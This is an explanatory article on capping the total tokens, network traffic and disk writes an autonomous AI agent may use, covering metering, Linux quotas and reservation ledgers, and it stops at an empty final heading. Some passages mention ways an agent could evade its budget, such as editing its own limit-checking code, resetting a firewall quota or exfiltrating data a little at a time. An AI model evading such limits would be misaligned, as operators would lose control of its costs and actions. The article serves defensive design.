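# Cumulative resource budgets for autonomous AI agents

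## What is a cumulative budget, and why do limits on single actions not bound a task?

A cumulative resource budget caps the total amount of a resource that an AI agent may use over one whole task. The resource can be tokens (the units of text by which providers measure and bill a language model's input and output), bytes sent and received over a network, or bytes written to storage. The budget does not refill over time, so an agent that has used 4 million of its 5 million tokens has 1 million left, whether that took an hour or a week.

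An agent here is a language model that a program calls in a loop and equips with tools. On each turn, the program sends the model its instructions and the record of the work so far. The model returns text, which may contain a request to run a tool, such as a web search, a shell command or a file upload. If it does, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns an answer instead of a tool request, or when something outside the loop stops it. The loop does not fix the number of turns. A research question might take four turns or four hundred, and the person who asked it usually does not know which.

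A task is one assignment from start to finish, including every retry and restart it causes and every sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts to do part of the work). The definition has to be this wide because anything left out of it is a place where consumption can go on without limit. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, a proposal for defending agents against attacks that waste tokens, take the same line. If c_a is the number of input and output tokens that model call a consumed, they define the consumption of a task as

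C_total = Σ c_a,

where the sum runs over all model calls, including the ones that control the agent from outside and the ones that help it recover after a failure. A cumulative budget B is then the requirement that C_total never exceed B.

Several resources can have budgets at once. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) gives each resource i its own budget b_i and running total c_i(t), and requires c_i(t) ≤ b_i for every i at all times. Its sample contract allows 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of iteration and $5 of external cost, and ends as soon as any one of these runs out. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes an operating layer for agents, also budgets the bytes read from and written to files and the bytes in requests and responses. It keeps budgets separate from permissions. A budget limits how much permitted work may run but doesn't authorise any of it, so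 an agent with a gigabyte of upload allowance left still needs permission to send anything to a given address. Most measurements published in 2026 concern tokens, and much less is known about how byte budgets behave in practice.

### Limits on single actions and limits on speed

Operators more often set per-action limits or rate limits. A per-action limit caps a single model call, tool call, upload or write. A rate limit caps consumption per unit of time, and the allowance refills as time passes. Both are useful, but neither limits the total a task can consume.

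If each action may consume at most L, then N actions consume at most N × L, so the total is bounded only if N is. An agent limited to 10 MB per upload can send 100 GB in 10,000 uploads without breaking the limit. A rate limit likewise bounds the total only if the running time is bounded. If the limit permits a burst of b and refills at r per second, at most b + rT can pass in T seconds. At 1 MB a second, an agent can send 86.4 GB in a day, and a limit of 200,000 tokens a minute permits 288 million tokens a day.

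The obvious reply is to bound N and T as well, and software for building agents generally lets developers do so. Ye and Tan compared eight widely used frameworks, LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK among them, and found a maximum number of iterations and a timeout in every one. All eight had rate limits and token limits at least in part. By Ye and Tan's account none had a budget for cost, or a rule that keeps the shares handed to sub-agents within the parent's total. (They were making the case for their own framework, and such products change quickly.)

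Capping both the number of iterations and what each action can consume does bound the total for one loop, but the bound is a poor fit. Suppose an operator wants no more than 1 GB to leave the system and allows single uploads of up to 10 MB. To guarantee the 1 GB limit by counting actions, the operator must stop the agent after 100 uploads. If the files are only 50 KB each, the agent stops after sending 5 MB, or 0.5% of the limit. Raising the count to suit small files removes the guarantee for large ones. A running total avoids this problem because it adds up what each action consumed. An iteration cap also usually applies to one loop, so a sub-agent or a restarted run may begin again from zero.

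Per-action limits are still useful alongside a cumulative budget. Chen and colleagues keep a ledger of cumulative tokens and separately limit the number of calls, the duration of each call, the size of each tool result and the total running time. The size limit stops a single enormous file from filling the record, even when the token budget is large enough to allow it.

### How input tokens accumulate

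The total amount uploaded grows in proportion to the number of actions, but the total number of tokens can grow much faster because a language model retains nothing from one call to the next. For the model to use on turn 40 what a tool returned on turn 3, the input on turn 40 must include that result. In the usual design, the input on every turn in between includes it too.

Let the fixed part of the input (instructions, tool descriptions, the user's request) be s tokens, and let each turn add a tokens to the record, counting both the model's own output and the tool's result. The first call sends s tokens, the second s + a, the third s + 2a, and call number k sends s + (k − 1)a. Over n turns the fixed part goes out n times, and the history contributes a × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)). The total input is therefore

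n·s + a·n(n − 1)/2.

The second term grows with the square of n. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a study of how malicious tools can run up an agent's bill, gives the same expression, with the average size of a tool's return in place of a. It describes this repeated billing as an ordinary cost of continuity in harmless work, and the attacks it studies exploit that existing cost.

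This example uses s = 5,000 and a = 2,000, which are modest figures for an agent that reads files or web pages. In the last column of the table, input that the provider has seen before costs a tenth of the normal rate.

| Turn | Input of that call | Total input so far | Total in full-price tokens, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 23,000 | 140,000 | 34,700 |
| 50 | 103,000 | 2,700,000 | 362,700 |
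| 100 | 203,000 | 10,400,000 | 1,222,700 |

Going from 50 turns to 100 roughly doubles the size of the largest call and nearly quadruples the total. No single call exceeds 203,000 tokens, so a per-call limit of 250,000 would never take effect. The run contains only 203,000 tokens of distinct text. The other 10.2 million tokens, 98% of the total, are text the model had already processed. By the sixth turn, the fixed part and the history have each contributed 30,000 tokens to the total, and after that the history contributes more.

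Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier tool results can re-enter the billable input whether the agent's own program reassembles the conversation record for each call or the provider stores it. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, doesn't change this. It made individual requests stateless, but the program that runs the agent still assembles the conversation.

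The total doesn't always grow quadratically, though, because models have a maximum input size, and many systems keep only a window of recent history or replace old material with a summary. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) works out the case of an ordinary dialogue whose history has to fit a fixed window. Once the window is full, token use per turn levels off and the session's total grows linearly. In the example above, a window of 105,000 tokens would fill on turn 51, and the hundred-turn total would be 7.95 million tokens instead of 10.4 million. The total still has no ceiling, since every further turn adds another 105,000 tokens.

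Summarizing an agent's history does not bound a task's total token use either. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context* notes that a checked summary can replace several old blocks of history, but that making the summary uses resources and may lose quality. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of such compression in agents, therefore includes the calls that write the summaries in its token count. It also distinguishes the largest prompt in a run from the sum of all the prompts. Compression usually starts when the prompt reaches some threshold, and the study observes that this threshold controls the largest prompt but does not bound the total.

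An operator could also delete the history, but this can make the agent fail tasks that depend on earlier results. Zhang and colleagues reran such tasks with models from two providers. With the history deleted, the agent succeeded on 2 of 12 tasks for each provider. With the history compressed, it succeeded on 10 of 12 for one and 11 of 12 for the other. Much of the growth is therefore necessary for the task, and a better design can slow it but not stop it.

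Such redesigns have substantially reduced measured token use. *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026) compared stateless and stateful versions of an agent that runs machine-learning experiments. On one task, the stateless version used 1.25 million tokens and the stateful version used 627,000. For 100 iterations with 3,000-token observations, the paper projects about 6 million tokens for the stateless version and 1.5 million for the stateful one. Even the larger projection is well under the roughly 15 million tokens that the formula gives for resending every such observation in full, so the formula is better read as an estimate of the simplest design's token use than as a forecast for any particular agent.

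### Why caching does not change the count

Providers reduce the cost of repeated input by caching. They store the results of processing a stretch of text, then reuse them and charge less when the next call begins with the same text. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), which traced the spending of coding agents round by round, calls the discount steep and caching essential for keeping the cost of long runs manageable. *Beyond Token Savings* estimates costs using a cached-input price of one-tenth the normal rate, the same as in the table.

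At that rate, and if every repeated token comes from the cache, the hundred-turn run costs as much as 1.2 million input tokens at full price, which cuts the input bill by 88%. The run still processes 10.4 million input tokens, and its cost still rises faster than the number of turns, with the second fifty turns costing more than twice as much as the first fifty. The saving is somewhat smaller with providers that also charge for putting text into the cache. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) lists these cache-creation tokens as a separate category, which the provider bills at a multiple of the input price.

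A token budget and a dollar budget therefore limit different things. Two runs that use the same number of tokens can differ in price several times over, depending on how many tokens came from the cache and how many were output, for which many providers charge more. Whoever sets the budget has to specify whether it limits tokens or dollars, and how it counts cached input.

OWASP (2026), a software-security non-profit, illustrates the rising cost per turn in its 2026 list of the top ten risks for language-model applications, as quoted by SC Media, a security news outlet. The cost climbs from roughly $0.001 on the first turn to about $0.50 by turn 100, and no single request trips a rate limit. If the cost rises linearly, one such session costs about $25. OWASP puts the total over many simultaneous or long-lived sessions at hundreds of dollars. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and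 they rise more steeply than those in the worked example. At a constant price per token, a 500-fold rise over 100 turns implies that each turn adds about five times as much text as the first prompt contained.

### Three purposes of a budget

People set cumulative budgets for three reasons, and a budget that serves one of them may do little for the others.

The most familiar purpose is to limit cost. Whoever pays for the tokens wants to know beforehand the most that a task can cost. Checking whether tasks succeed can miss waste because, as Chen and colleagues point out, an agent may accomplish its objective while consuming far more than it needed. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran. Money is the natural unit for this purpose, and a small overshoot loses only a little of it.

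A budget can also help keep a shared service available. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that make models generate too much, starts from the fact that computing capacity is limited and expensive, so efficient use lets a provider serve more people and answer each of them faster. When one agent uses too much, other users wait longer. But a service fails when it gets too much load at once, and a cumulative budget limits only the total an agent uses, not when it uses it. A thousand agents, each well within its own budget, can still overload a server if they all start in the same minute. The rate limit is the main protection against this. The budget adds protection against an agent that runs at its full permitted rate and never stops.

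The remaining purpose is to limit harm, since actions that are each acceptable may not be acceptable in total. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) takes this as its opening research question. It simulates a fleet of 50 agents that make purchases, adds up the part of each purchase's value that remains at risk, and tests whether a shared ledger can keep the unapproved part of this total under a tolerance of $250,000. The ledger covers a whole fleet over 1,000 simulated time steps, whereas a cumulative budget in the strict sense covers one task. A simulation also cannot show how often real agents' actions add up to such losses. The same reasoning applies to data. An agent with legitimate access to customer records may have to send a few of them to a payment service, but if it sends all of them, a few at a time, it is committing exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of a system.

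A budget meant to limit data leaks should not refill. Leaked data can't be recovered, and an allowance that renews each day lets the same amount leak again. Money is also a bad unit for this budget, because sending a gigabyte of customer records costs almost nothing and would barely count against a spending cap. Even a cap in bytes limits only harms that grow with the amount of data sent, and the harm from a stolen password doesn't depend on its size.

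### Earlier quotas: shared computers, mobile agents and Ethereum

Limits on what a program may consume are much older than language models. On the shared Unix machines of the 1980s, administrators could give each user a disk quota. The quota limits the amount stored at a given moment, so a program that writes and deletes files all day may never reach it. Unix limits on processor time are closer to a cumulative budget, because a program cannot recover the time it has used. However, they apply to a single process, and a child process starts with its own count at zero. In the early 1990s, the company General Magic faced the problem with Telescript, its language for mobile agents, which were programs that travelled between networked computers to run errands for a person. The patent by White, Helgeson and Steedman attaches to each agent a permit that sets its capabilities and resource allowances,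 to prevent excessive use of the network, whether unauthorised or inadvertent. A 1994 mailing-list post, *More crypto in real life…*, describes the permit more fully. It set a maximum lifetime, a maximum size and a maximum overall expenditure in units called teleclicks, and it governed whether the agent could clone itself. The aim was to protect owners from faulty agents that might "run away" at their expense, and service providers from malicious ones. *Info on Telescript*, another description from the period, calls secure permits crucial for stopping agents from making clones until the system crashed.

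Ethereum, a blockchain that has run users' programs since 2015, applies a cumulative budget to every transaction. Each elementary operation uses a set amount of a unit called gas, and the sender states the transaction's gas limit in advance. When one program calls another, the second draws on the gas the first has left, so splitting up the work does not increase the budget. If the gas runs out, execution stops and the network undoes the transaction's changes, but the sender still pays for the computation. *Token Budgets* cites Ethereum's specification, and a gas limit closely resembles a token budget. The one large difference is that Ethereum can calculate the charge for an operation before executing it, while a language model's token consumption, as Ye and Tan stress, varies randomly from call to call and is known only afterward.

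## How are tokens, traffic and writes counted, and where can they be stopped?

A cap needs a meter, the component that measures how much of a resource an agent has used. Tokens, network traffic and disk writes each need a different meter. Two meters for the same resource can give very different totals, depending on what they include. A meter's location also matters, because a program that counts an agent's tokens exactly may have no record of what a shell command sent over the network.

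### Tokens

When a model call ends, the provider normally reports how many input tokens it processed, how many of them came from its cache, and how many output tokens the model produced. Many current models also write reasoning tokens to work through the problem before answering. Providers commonly bill these as output, but may return only a summary of the reasoning or none of it. If a model writes 8,000 hidden reasoning tokens and a 200-token answer, a program that counts the text it receives records 200 output tokens, while the provider bills for 8,200. The program therefore has to rely on the provider's report, which arrives only after the provider has done the work.

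Ye and Tan divide a token budget into input, reasoning and output. The task largely fixes the input, they argue, so the part an agent can control is

B_ctrl = B_tok − r_in,

the total budget minus the input tokens. With 100,000 tokens and a 70,000-token document to read, an agent has 30,000 left for thinking and answering. This works well for a single call. Over a long loop the agent has more influence on its input than the formula suggests, because its own earlier output and the tool results it asked for make up most of what the program sends.

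Token counts also differ between models because each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The same file might be 10,000 tokens for one model and 12,000 for another, so a token budget covers a different amount of text when the operator switches models. Software that estimates a prompt's size before sending it needs the model's tokenizer or a safety margin.

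The different kinds of token also have different prices, and some budgets weight them to reflect this. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, use weights in a benchmark where agents must label millions of items cheaply. Each agent gets 10 hours and 5 million tokens, counted as

uncached input + (cached input ÷ 10) + (2 × output).

The weights make a large difference in long runs. The agent in the earlier worked example starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 2,000 on each turn. If 500 of those 2,000 are output and all repeated input comes from the cache, the agent can finish 68 turns on a budget of 5 million when every token counts equally, and 208 turns with the weights of Sonthalia and colleagues.

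The same weighted token count can cost different amounts on different models, because their prices per token differ. In the benchmark, every model had the same 5-million-token cap, yet the average reported cost of a run ranged from $0.22 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to $29.02 for Opus 5. Some of that gap may come from runs that ended before reaching the cap. An operator who uses one model can set the weights to match its prices, so that the token budget closely tracks the bill. An operator who uses several models needs either separate weights for each one or a budget in dollars.

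### Network traffic

A network meter should count outgoing traffic (egress) separately from incoming traffic (ingress). *IP Accounting and Access Lists with systemd* (2017) introduces a traffic counter in systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux machines. In one example, a command downloads a PDF, receiving 231 KB and sending 3.7 KB. A combined cap would have to allow about 235 KB for this download, and an agent could use that allowance to send out 235 KB of private data instead. Separate caps could allow the download while limiting outgoing data to a few kilobytes.

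Meters also differ in how they measure a message's size. In the same post, the network test command ping sends 56 bytes of content (the payload) in each packet, but the systemd counter records 84 because it includes the headers, which carry addresses and other control information. Headers are a third of the count here, but only around 3% in a large upload, where each packet carries far more content. Encryption and resending lost packets also add bytes. Compression can greatly reduce the count, so a 100 MB cap on network bytes may let through several hundred megabytes of plain-text customer records.

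Calls to a hosted model are also network traffic. The hundred-turn run in the earlier example sends 10.4 million input tokens, or about 42 MB of egress at roughly four bytes of English text per token, if the agent's program resends the whole history on every turn. An operator who wants to limit uploads to 10 MB therefore has to count traffic to the model provider separately, or the model calls alone will exceed the limit. However, if the provider is exempt from the cap, everything the agent reads can be sent there without counting against it.

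The number of requests needs its own limit, because a 10 MB cap still permits 20,000 requests of 500 bytes, each of which could place an order or delete a record. The AWS guidance page *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* also recommends a separate cap on tool calls to control costs. Each call may incur a fee from the outside service, and the model uses tokens to process the result.

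An agent can cause data transfers that never cross its own network interface. For example, it might ask a cloud storage service to copy 500 GB into another customer's account. A meter on the agent's machine can record only the few hundred bytes of the request, because the service moves the 500 GB between its own computers. When a model provider runs a web search on its own servers, the pages also reach the agent's model as input tokens without passing through the agent's machine. Similarly, *Agent libOS* does not claim to prevent a trusted recipient from forwarding data after delivery. Only the remote service can measure such transfers, so the operator must set the cap there or withhold permission to start them.

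### Bytes written and bytes stored

If an agent writes a 1 GB file and then overwrites it 1,000 times, it has written about 1 TB (bytes written) but stores only 1 GB (resident bytes). A limit on resident bytes keeps the disk from filling up, but it doesn't limit wear on a solid-state drive, which depends on how much the agent writes, or the load on a storage system shared with other users.

The number of bytes written also depends on where they are counted. Linux usually holds newly written data in memory before sending it to the disk, so it counts the bytes that a program passes to the system separately from the bytes that go to storage. *proc_pid_io(5)*, the manual page for these counters, explains that the storage count can be too high. If a program writes 1 MB to a file and deletes the file before the data reaches the disk, Linux still counts a 1 MB write, and a third counter records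 the cancelled write. Counts of bytes read can differ too. In the manual's sample output, a process has read 324 million bytes, none of them from storage.

These counters cover a process and the child processes it has waited for. An agent's shell command can start a background process that nothing waits for, and the parent's count then omits that process's writes. To cover a whole task, an operator can instead put every process the agent starts into a control group (cgroup), a set of processes that Linux measures and limits together.

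### Which Linux mechanisms cap a total?

Most of the Linux mechanisms that look suitable for a byte budget either count bytes without limiting them or limit something other than the total.

| Mechanism | What it measures | What it can cap |
|---|---|---|
| Filesystem quota | Space and number of files in use | Amount stored |
| cgroup `io.stat` | Bytes read from and written to each device | Nothing, it only counts |
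| cgroup `io.max` | Bytes and operations per second | Rate |
| systemd `IPAccounting` | Network bytes and packets for each service | Nothing, it only counts |
| nftables `quota` | Bytes in packets that match a firewall rule | Total |

A quota in nftables, the Linux firewall system, is a cumulative budget for network traffic. The nftables wiki's *Quotas* page describes how an administrator can give a firewall rule a byte threshold. The firewall adds up the traffic that reaches the rule, and the rule applies either until the count exceeds the threshold or only afterwards. One of the wiki's examples accepts 100 MB of traffic to a port used for internet telephony and then drops every further packet. The allowance doesn't refill with time, but an administrator can reset the count with one command. Missing Link Electronics' *nft quota*, an online copy of older kernel source code, shows that the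 firewall adds the length of each packet to the running total, so the quota counts headers as well as payload.

A quota covers only the traffic that the administrator's rules send to it. The wiki's sample rules stop unencrypted web traffic after 500 MB but leave encrypted web traffic unlimited. An agent under those rules could keep uploading by using an https address, so a task's egress quota has to cover every port and protocol the agent can use. This is practical because several rules can share one named quota.

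A careless setting can also let the budget reset repeatedly. When Netfilter, the project behind nftables, added quotas in 2016, its example gave each source address 50 MB but deleted the address's record after 60 seconds without traffic. If an operator applied this rule to an agent's outbound traffic, the agent could send 50 MB, wait a minute and send another 50 MB, which could add up to roughly 70 GB over a day.

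The operator must also tie the quota to one task, since other programs on the machine use the network too. *systemd.resource-control(5)*, the manual page for systemd's resource settings, explains that if the task runs as a systemd service, the `NFTSet` setting can add the service's cgroup to a list that firewall rules can refer to. Linux gives the cgroup a new number each time the service restarts, and systemd updates the list with the new number. The operator could then have the firewall drop the service's outgoing packets once a named quota is full.

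However, systemd ignores any failure to update that list. The agent could then run with a quota that matches none of its traffic, so the operator should send test traffic first and check that the count rises. The manual also describes a stricter alternative, in which the operator supplies a small filter program that the kernel runs on every packet. This program could keep its own running total. If the machine doesn't support these filters, the service fails, which is safer than running without a budget.

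systemd's own traffic counter has gaps that matter for a budget. According to *IP Accounting and Access Lists with systemd*, it covers only ordinary internet connections. A program with the right to send raw packets can bypass it, and the post recommends blocking that type of connection as well. The counter also starts only when the administrator turns it on, so traffic from before that moment is missing.

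None of the mechanisms in the table caps the total amount written to disk. The Linux kernel documentation's *Quota subsystem* describes filesystem quotas with a soft limit, which a user may exceed for a grace period, and a hard limit. Both limit the space and number of files in use, not the total bytes written. A process with the administrative privilege `CAP_SYS_RESOURCE` can exceed even the hard limit.

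The Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2* describes `io.max`, which sets a maximum number of bytes per second and delays reads or writes that would exceed it. A limit of 5 MB a second, the example value in the systemd manual, still permits 432 GB of writes in a day. An operator can cap the total by combining this limit with the cumulative counters in `io.stat`. A monitoring program outside the agent reads the total every few seconds and stops the cgroup once it reaches the budget. The rate limit bounds the overshoot, which is the consumption beyond the budget. If the monitor checks every 10 seconds and the limit is 5 MB a second, the overshoot is up to about 50 MB, plus any short burst that Linux permits and any data still waiting in memory.

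However, the cgroup counters can attribute writes to the wrong group, because Linux sends much of the data to disk later and has to work out afterwards which cgroup produced it. The kernel documentation lists five filesystems that support this tracking, including the common ext4, xfs and btrfs. On any other filesystem, Linux assigns these delayed writes to the top-level group, so the task's own total is too low. Even on a supported filesystem, Linux is likely to misattribute a significant portion of the traffic when several cgroups write to the same file at once. Giving each task its own files avoids this sharing problem.

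### Four places to enforce a cap

An operator can enforce a budget in the agent's own program, in a gateway (a service outside the agent's control that its calls must pass through), in the operating system or virtual machine, or at the model provider. None of these places has complete information.

| Place | What it can measure | What it misses | Who could change the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own program | Reported tokens, tool calls and their results | Traffic and writes by commands it starts | The operator, or an agent able to edit the program or its settings |
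| Gateway | Model and tool calls, size of requests and replies | Local disk writes, connections that bypass it | The gateway's administrator |
| Operating system or virtual machine | Packets and disk writes from every process | Tokens, transfers between remote services | Anyone with administrator rights there |
| Model provider | Every token it bills, including hidden reasoning | Other providers, local tools, disk writes | The owner of the account |

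The agent's program is the easiest place to start, because each call can already be matched to its task there. The limit has to be in the code, since earlier research cited by Ye and Tan found that models often exceed a tight token budget set in their instructions. A check in code doesn't depend on the model following instructions, but it can fail if the agent has a shell and permission to change the program's files. It can also miss some usage. In the benchmark of Sonthalia and colleagues, agents may write scripts that call the model directly. Those calls count against the budget, but a program that counted only the calls in its own loop would miss them.

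A gateway closes that gap if the agent's model calls have no other route. AWS recommends putting cost controls outside the agent's control loop, with spending rules at a gateway, to help prevent an agent from getting around its budget through manipulated prompts. The gateway still needs a firewall, because any program that can open a direct connection can avoid the gateway's meter.

Sonthalia and colleagues routed all of their agents' internet access through a proxy, which tracked what the agents accessed and blocked pages that would reveal the answers. They also audited every run afterwards in case the blocklist had missed some sources. The benchmark's budgets are separate from the proxy and cover tokens and time.

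The operating system is the best place to count bytes, because every local process has to use it to reach the network or the disk. However, it can't distinguish useful uploads from harmful ones, and encryption hides the token counts in the provider's replies. An agent with full administrator rights inside a virtual machine could also reset an nftables quota there with a single command. The operator can prevent this by enforcing the quota on the host machine, where the agent has no account.

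The provider has the most accurate token count, but it normally bills by account or access key and doesn't record where one task ends and the next begins. To cap each task at the provider, an operator would need a separate key for each task and a provider that offers caps on keys. Billing data can also arrive late. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* sets the goal of detecting a sudden rise in an agent's costs within minutes, rather than days later through billing data. If an agent uses 200,000 tokens a minute, each hour of delay adds 12 million tokens to the overshoot. Before relying on a provider's spending cap, an operator needs to find out how soon a finished call counts against it, and whether the cap blocks further calls or only sends an alert.

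These differences favour combining several limits. A gateway can cap tokens and requests, the host machine can cap outgoing traffic, and a monitor on the host can stop a task that writes too much. A spending cap at the provider is a backstop for anything the other meters miss.

### How *Agent libOS* budgets bytes

*Agent libOS* is a research prototype that puts many of these meters into one layer between the agent and the machine. Its budgets cover:

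- model calls and tool calls
- bytes read from and written to files
- bytes in requests and responses to remote services, over two protocols (JSON-RPC and the Model Context Protocol)
- system calls from scripts that the agent writes
- running time, processor time and peak memory of the programs it starts

The runtime counts each use toward the process responsible and every process above it, so a parent's total includes what its children used. Unlike the other items, which are cumulative, peak memory is the most memory a program has held at any one moment.

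Before each model call, the runtime described in the paper reserves budget for one call and for the most tokens its settings allow. But one such "logical" call can involve several requests, for example when the runtime retries after a failed connection. The runtime records these attempts as details of the same call. The paper therefore states that its counters do not give the exact number of requests, the provider's bill or the money spent. An operator with a strict dollar limit would still need to compare the runtime's records with the provider's.

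Its byte budgets cover only reads, writes and requests that pass through the runtime, and the paper doesn't claim the isolation that an operating-system kernel can provide. If the operator lets the agent run an ordinary program, that program has the same rights on the machine as the user who started the runtime. The published list includes the time and memory of such programs but doesn't mention the bytes they write or send. To limit those bytes, the operator needs the operating-system controls described above.

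### What current tools enforce

Docker makes a tool for running agents, and its documentation page *Budget* describes three optional limits: money, total input and output tokens, and working time. An agent has no budget unless the operator sets one. The time limit counts the combined length of the agents' turns and excludes time the user spends reading or typing between them. A budget covers every message in a session, and a new session starts from zero. It therefore limits a task's total use only if the task begins and ends within one session.

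Docker checks the limits between turns, so a session can overshoot by up to one turn. The agent from the earlier example uses 96,000 input tokens in eight calls, which is under the documentation's sample limit of 100,000 tokens. The ninth call brings the total to 117,000 before the next check, 17% over the limit even without counting output. The documentation advises leaving some headroom for this reason.

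The money limit has a larger gap. If Docker has no price for a model, as may happen with a privately hosted one, it displays a warning but adds nothing to the measured cost for the model's tokens. The operator can enter a price by hand. Without one, an agent that uses only unpriced models could run indefinitely under a 50-cent limit, unless a token or time limit stops it.

AWS recommends limits for each cycle of an agent's loop, each task and each day, with a check before every call. The task limit is a cumulative budget, but the daily limit isn't, because it resets. AWS also recommends capping the growth of the agent's conversation record. Customers have to build these controls themselves from several AWS services. In AWS's five-level description of how organisations manage agent costs, such limits first become systematic at level three. At level one, organisations have no budgets for individual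 agents and discover overruns from the monthly bill. AWS's advice is built around its own products and doesn't include measurements of how well the limits work.

Of the eight agent toolkits that Ye and Tan compared, seven have built-in token limits and LangGraph has partial support. The comparison doesn't distinguish limits on one response from limits on a whole task, so developers need to check which kind a toolkit has. Docker uses the name `max_tokens` for both. Its documentation explains that `max_tokens` in a budget limits the cumulative total, while the model setting with the same name limits a single response.

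None of Docker's list of limits, AWS's guidance or the comparison of the eight toolkits includes a cap on total bytes per task. Other products may have one, but operators using these tools have to add it separately. They can cap network traffic with the existing Linux firewall, but to cap disk writes they have to add a monitor or use a runtime such as *Agent libOS*.

### Separate caps and a single sum of money

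A single budget in dollars would be simpler than a list of caps. If x_i is the amount of resource i that a task uses and p_i is its price, the budget M requires

Σ p_i x_i ≤ M.

But this allows an agent to spend the whole sum on one resource, up to M ÷ p_i units of it. With a $5 budget and outgoing data at 10 cents a gigabyte, an agent could send 50 GB, even if its task required only a few megabytes. Writing to a local disk costs nothing per byte, so the budget doesn't limit it. The limits also change with prices. If a provider halves the price of its model, the same $5 buys twice as many tokens.

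When each resource has its own cap, as in the contracts of Ye and Tan, an agent with many unused tokens still can't exceed its upload limit. A dollar cap is still useful alongside the others because it limits total spending across models and services with very different prices.

A drawback of separate caps is that the operator has to choose several numbers, any of which may be too low. A research task that downloads large data files but needs little reasoning could hit its ingress cap with most of its tokens unused. To spot this early, Ye and Tan suggest dividing the amount used of each resource, including time, by its cap and taking the highest result. An agent that has used 20% of its tokens and 95% of its egress allowance is at 95% on this measure. Averaging the two would give 57.5%, which would obscure the risk that the next upload might end the task.

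## How is the cap kept when the cost of a call is known only afterwards?

A provider reports a model call's token use only afterwards, so a program that checks the running total between calls can't stop the call that crosses the cap. The overshoot is at most one call if the agent makes calls one at a time, but it can be as many as ten if ten run at once.

Under Ye and Tan's definition, a contract is violated when consumption c_i reaches or exceeds the budget b_i for some resource i. A program can test this only after a call has used the tokens, which is too late to keep the cap. The program therefore has to decide before the call, when it can know only the most the call could use. Card payments at petrol pumps work this way. The bank sets aside a fixed maximum before the customer starts pumping, then replaces it with the price of the fuel.

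### Reserve, send, settle

The gateway in the design of Chen and colleagues handles every model call in this order:

1. It computes a quote, which is the most tokens the call could use.
2. It checks that the quote fits into the remaining budget and sets that amount aside as a reservation. The check and the reservation form one indivisible step, and the gateway saves the reservation to permanent storage.
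3. It sends the request to the provider.
4. When the provider's usage report arrives, it settles the call by replacing the reservation with the measured cost.
5. It returns the unused part of the reservation to the budget.

The quote is

q = I + δ + O_max.

I is the number of tokens in the complete request, including the instructions, the tool descriptions and the retained history. δ is a fixed margin for counting errors. O_max is the maximum output length, a setting sent with the request and enforced by the provider. The gateway can count the input quite accurately because the text already exists, but it can't predict the output length, so it uses O_max. Chen and colleagues set O_max to 16,000 tokens for one of their models and 32,000 for the other.

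A tool call has a token quote of zero because running a tool uses no model tokens. The tool's result becomes part of the next model call's input, and the gateway can count it before making that call. If a tool unexpectedly returns a 50,000-token file, the quote for the next model call rises by 50,000 tokens, and the gateway can still refuse the model call.

The gateway settles each call at its measured cost, even if the reply is useless. It withholds the reply until it has checked the result and any side effects. If the check fails, the agent never receives the reply, but the tokens used still count against the budget.

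### Why the total stays under the cap

Let H be the cap, S the total of all settled costs, and P the total of all outstanding reservations. The gateway admits a call with quote q only if

S + P + q ≤ H.

At the start, S and P are both zero, so S + P ≤ H. A reservation raises P by q, and the admission rule keeps S + P at or below H. A settlement lowers P by q and raises S by the measured cost c, so S + P does not rise if c ≤ q. No other event changes S or P, so S + P never exceeds H.

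The cap also holds while calls are running. Each running call has used at most its quote, so consumption at any moment is at most S + P. When every call has settled, P is zero and the task's total consumption is S, which is at most H.

Chen and colleagues write the same rule as an equation that has to balance after every step:

H = S_settled + P_inflight + A_node + A_ordinary + A_recovery.

The three A terms are unspent tokens. A_node belongs to subtasks that already have a budget, A_ordinary is not yet assigned, and A_recovery is a reserve for resuming interrupted work. Operations only move tokens between terms, and no term can be negative, so S_settled can't exceed H.

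The proof is short because it assumes the difficult parts, namely that every call goes through the ledger and that no call costs more than its quote. It also assumes that the check and the reservation happen as one indivisible step, since otherwise two calls could both pass the check before either one changed P.

### An example with two simultaneous calls

Suppose the cap is 100,000 tokens, the agent has used 70,000, and it starts two calls, A and B, at the same time. Each call has 10,000 input tokens and an output limit of 8,000, so each quote is 18,000.

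A gateway that checks without reserving computes 70,000 + 18,000 = 88,000 for each of the two calls and admits both. If each call uses its full 18,000, the total reaches 106,000. *Agent libOS* distinguishes preflight checks from reservations for this reason. A preflight check rejects a call that can't fit in the remaining budget but reserves nothing for a call that can.

With reservations, the ledger develops like this:

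| Event | Settled | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70,000 | 0 | 30,000 |
| Gateway reserves 18,000 for A | 70,000 | 18,000 | 12,000 |
| B requests 18,000 and has to wait | 70,000 | 18,000 | 12,000 |
| A settles at 15,000 | 85,000 | 0 | 15,000 |
| Gateway reserves 15,000 for a shortened B | 85,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| B settles at 12,000 | 97,000 | 0 | 3,000 |

It makes sense for B to wait at first, because A might use much less than its quote. If A had settled at 12,000 or less, B would have fitted unchanged. A call may still fit as long as its quote is no more than H − S. Once the quote exceeds that, no refund can make the call fit, and the gateway should refuse it.

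After A settles at 15,000, B fits only if the gateway lowers B's output limit from 8,000 to 5,000. Lowering the limit keeps the cap but may ruin the reply. A model that reaches its output limit stops wherever it is, possibly halfway through a tool request, and the operator still pays for the fragment. When Chen and colleagues' system grants a subtask its budget, it is not allowed to lower the output limit to fit a request that is too large. It suspends ordinary work instead. Shortening B is reasonable if the agent needs only a brief answer, but risky if B has to write a long file.

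### When a call costs more than its quote

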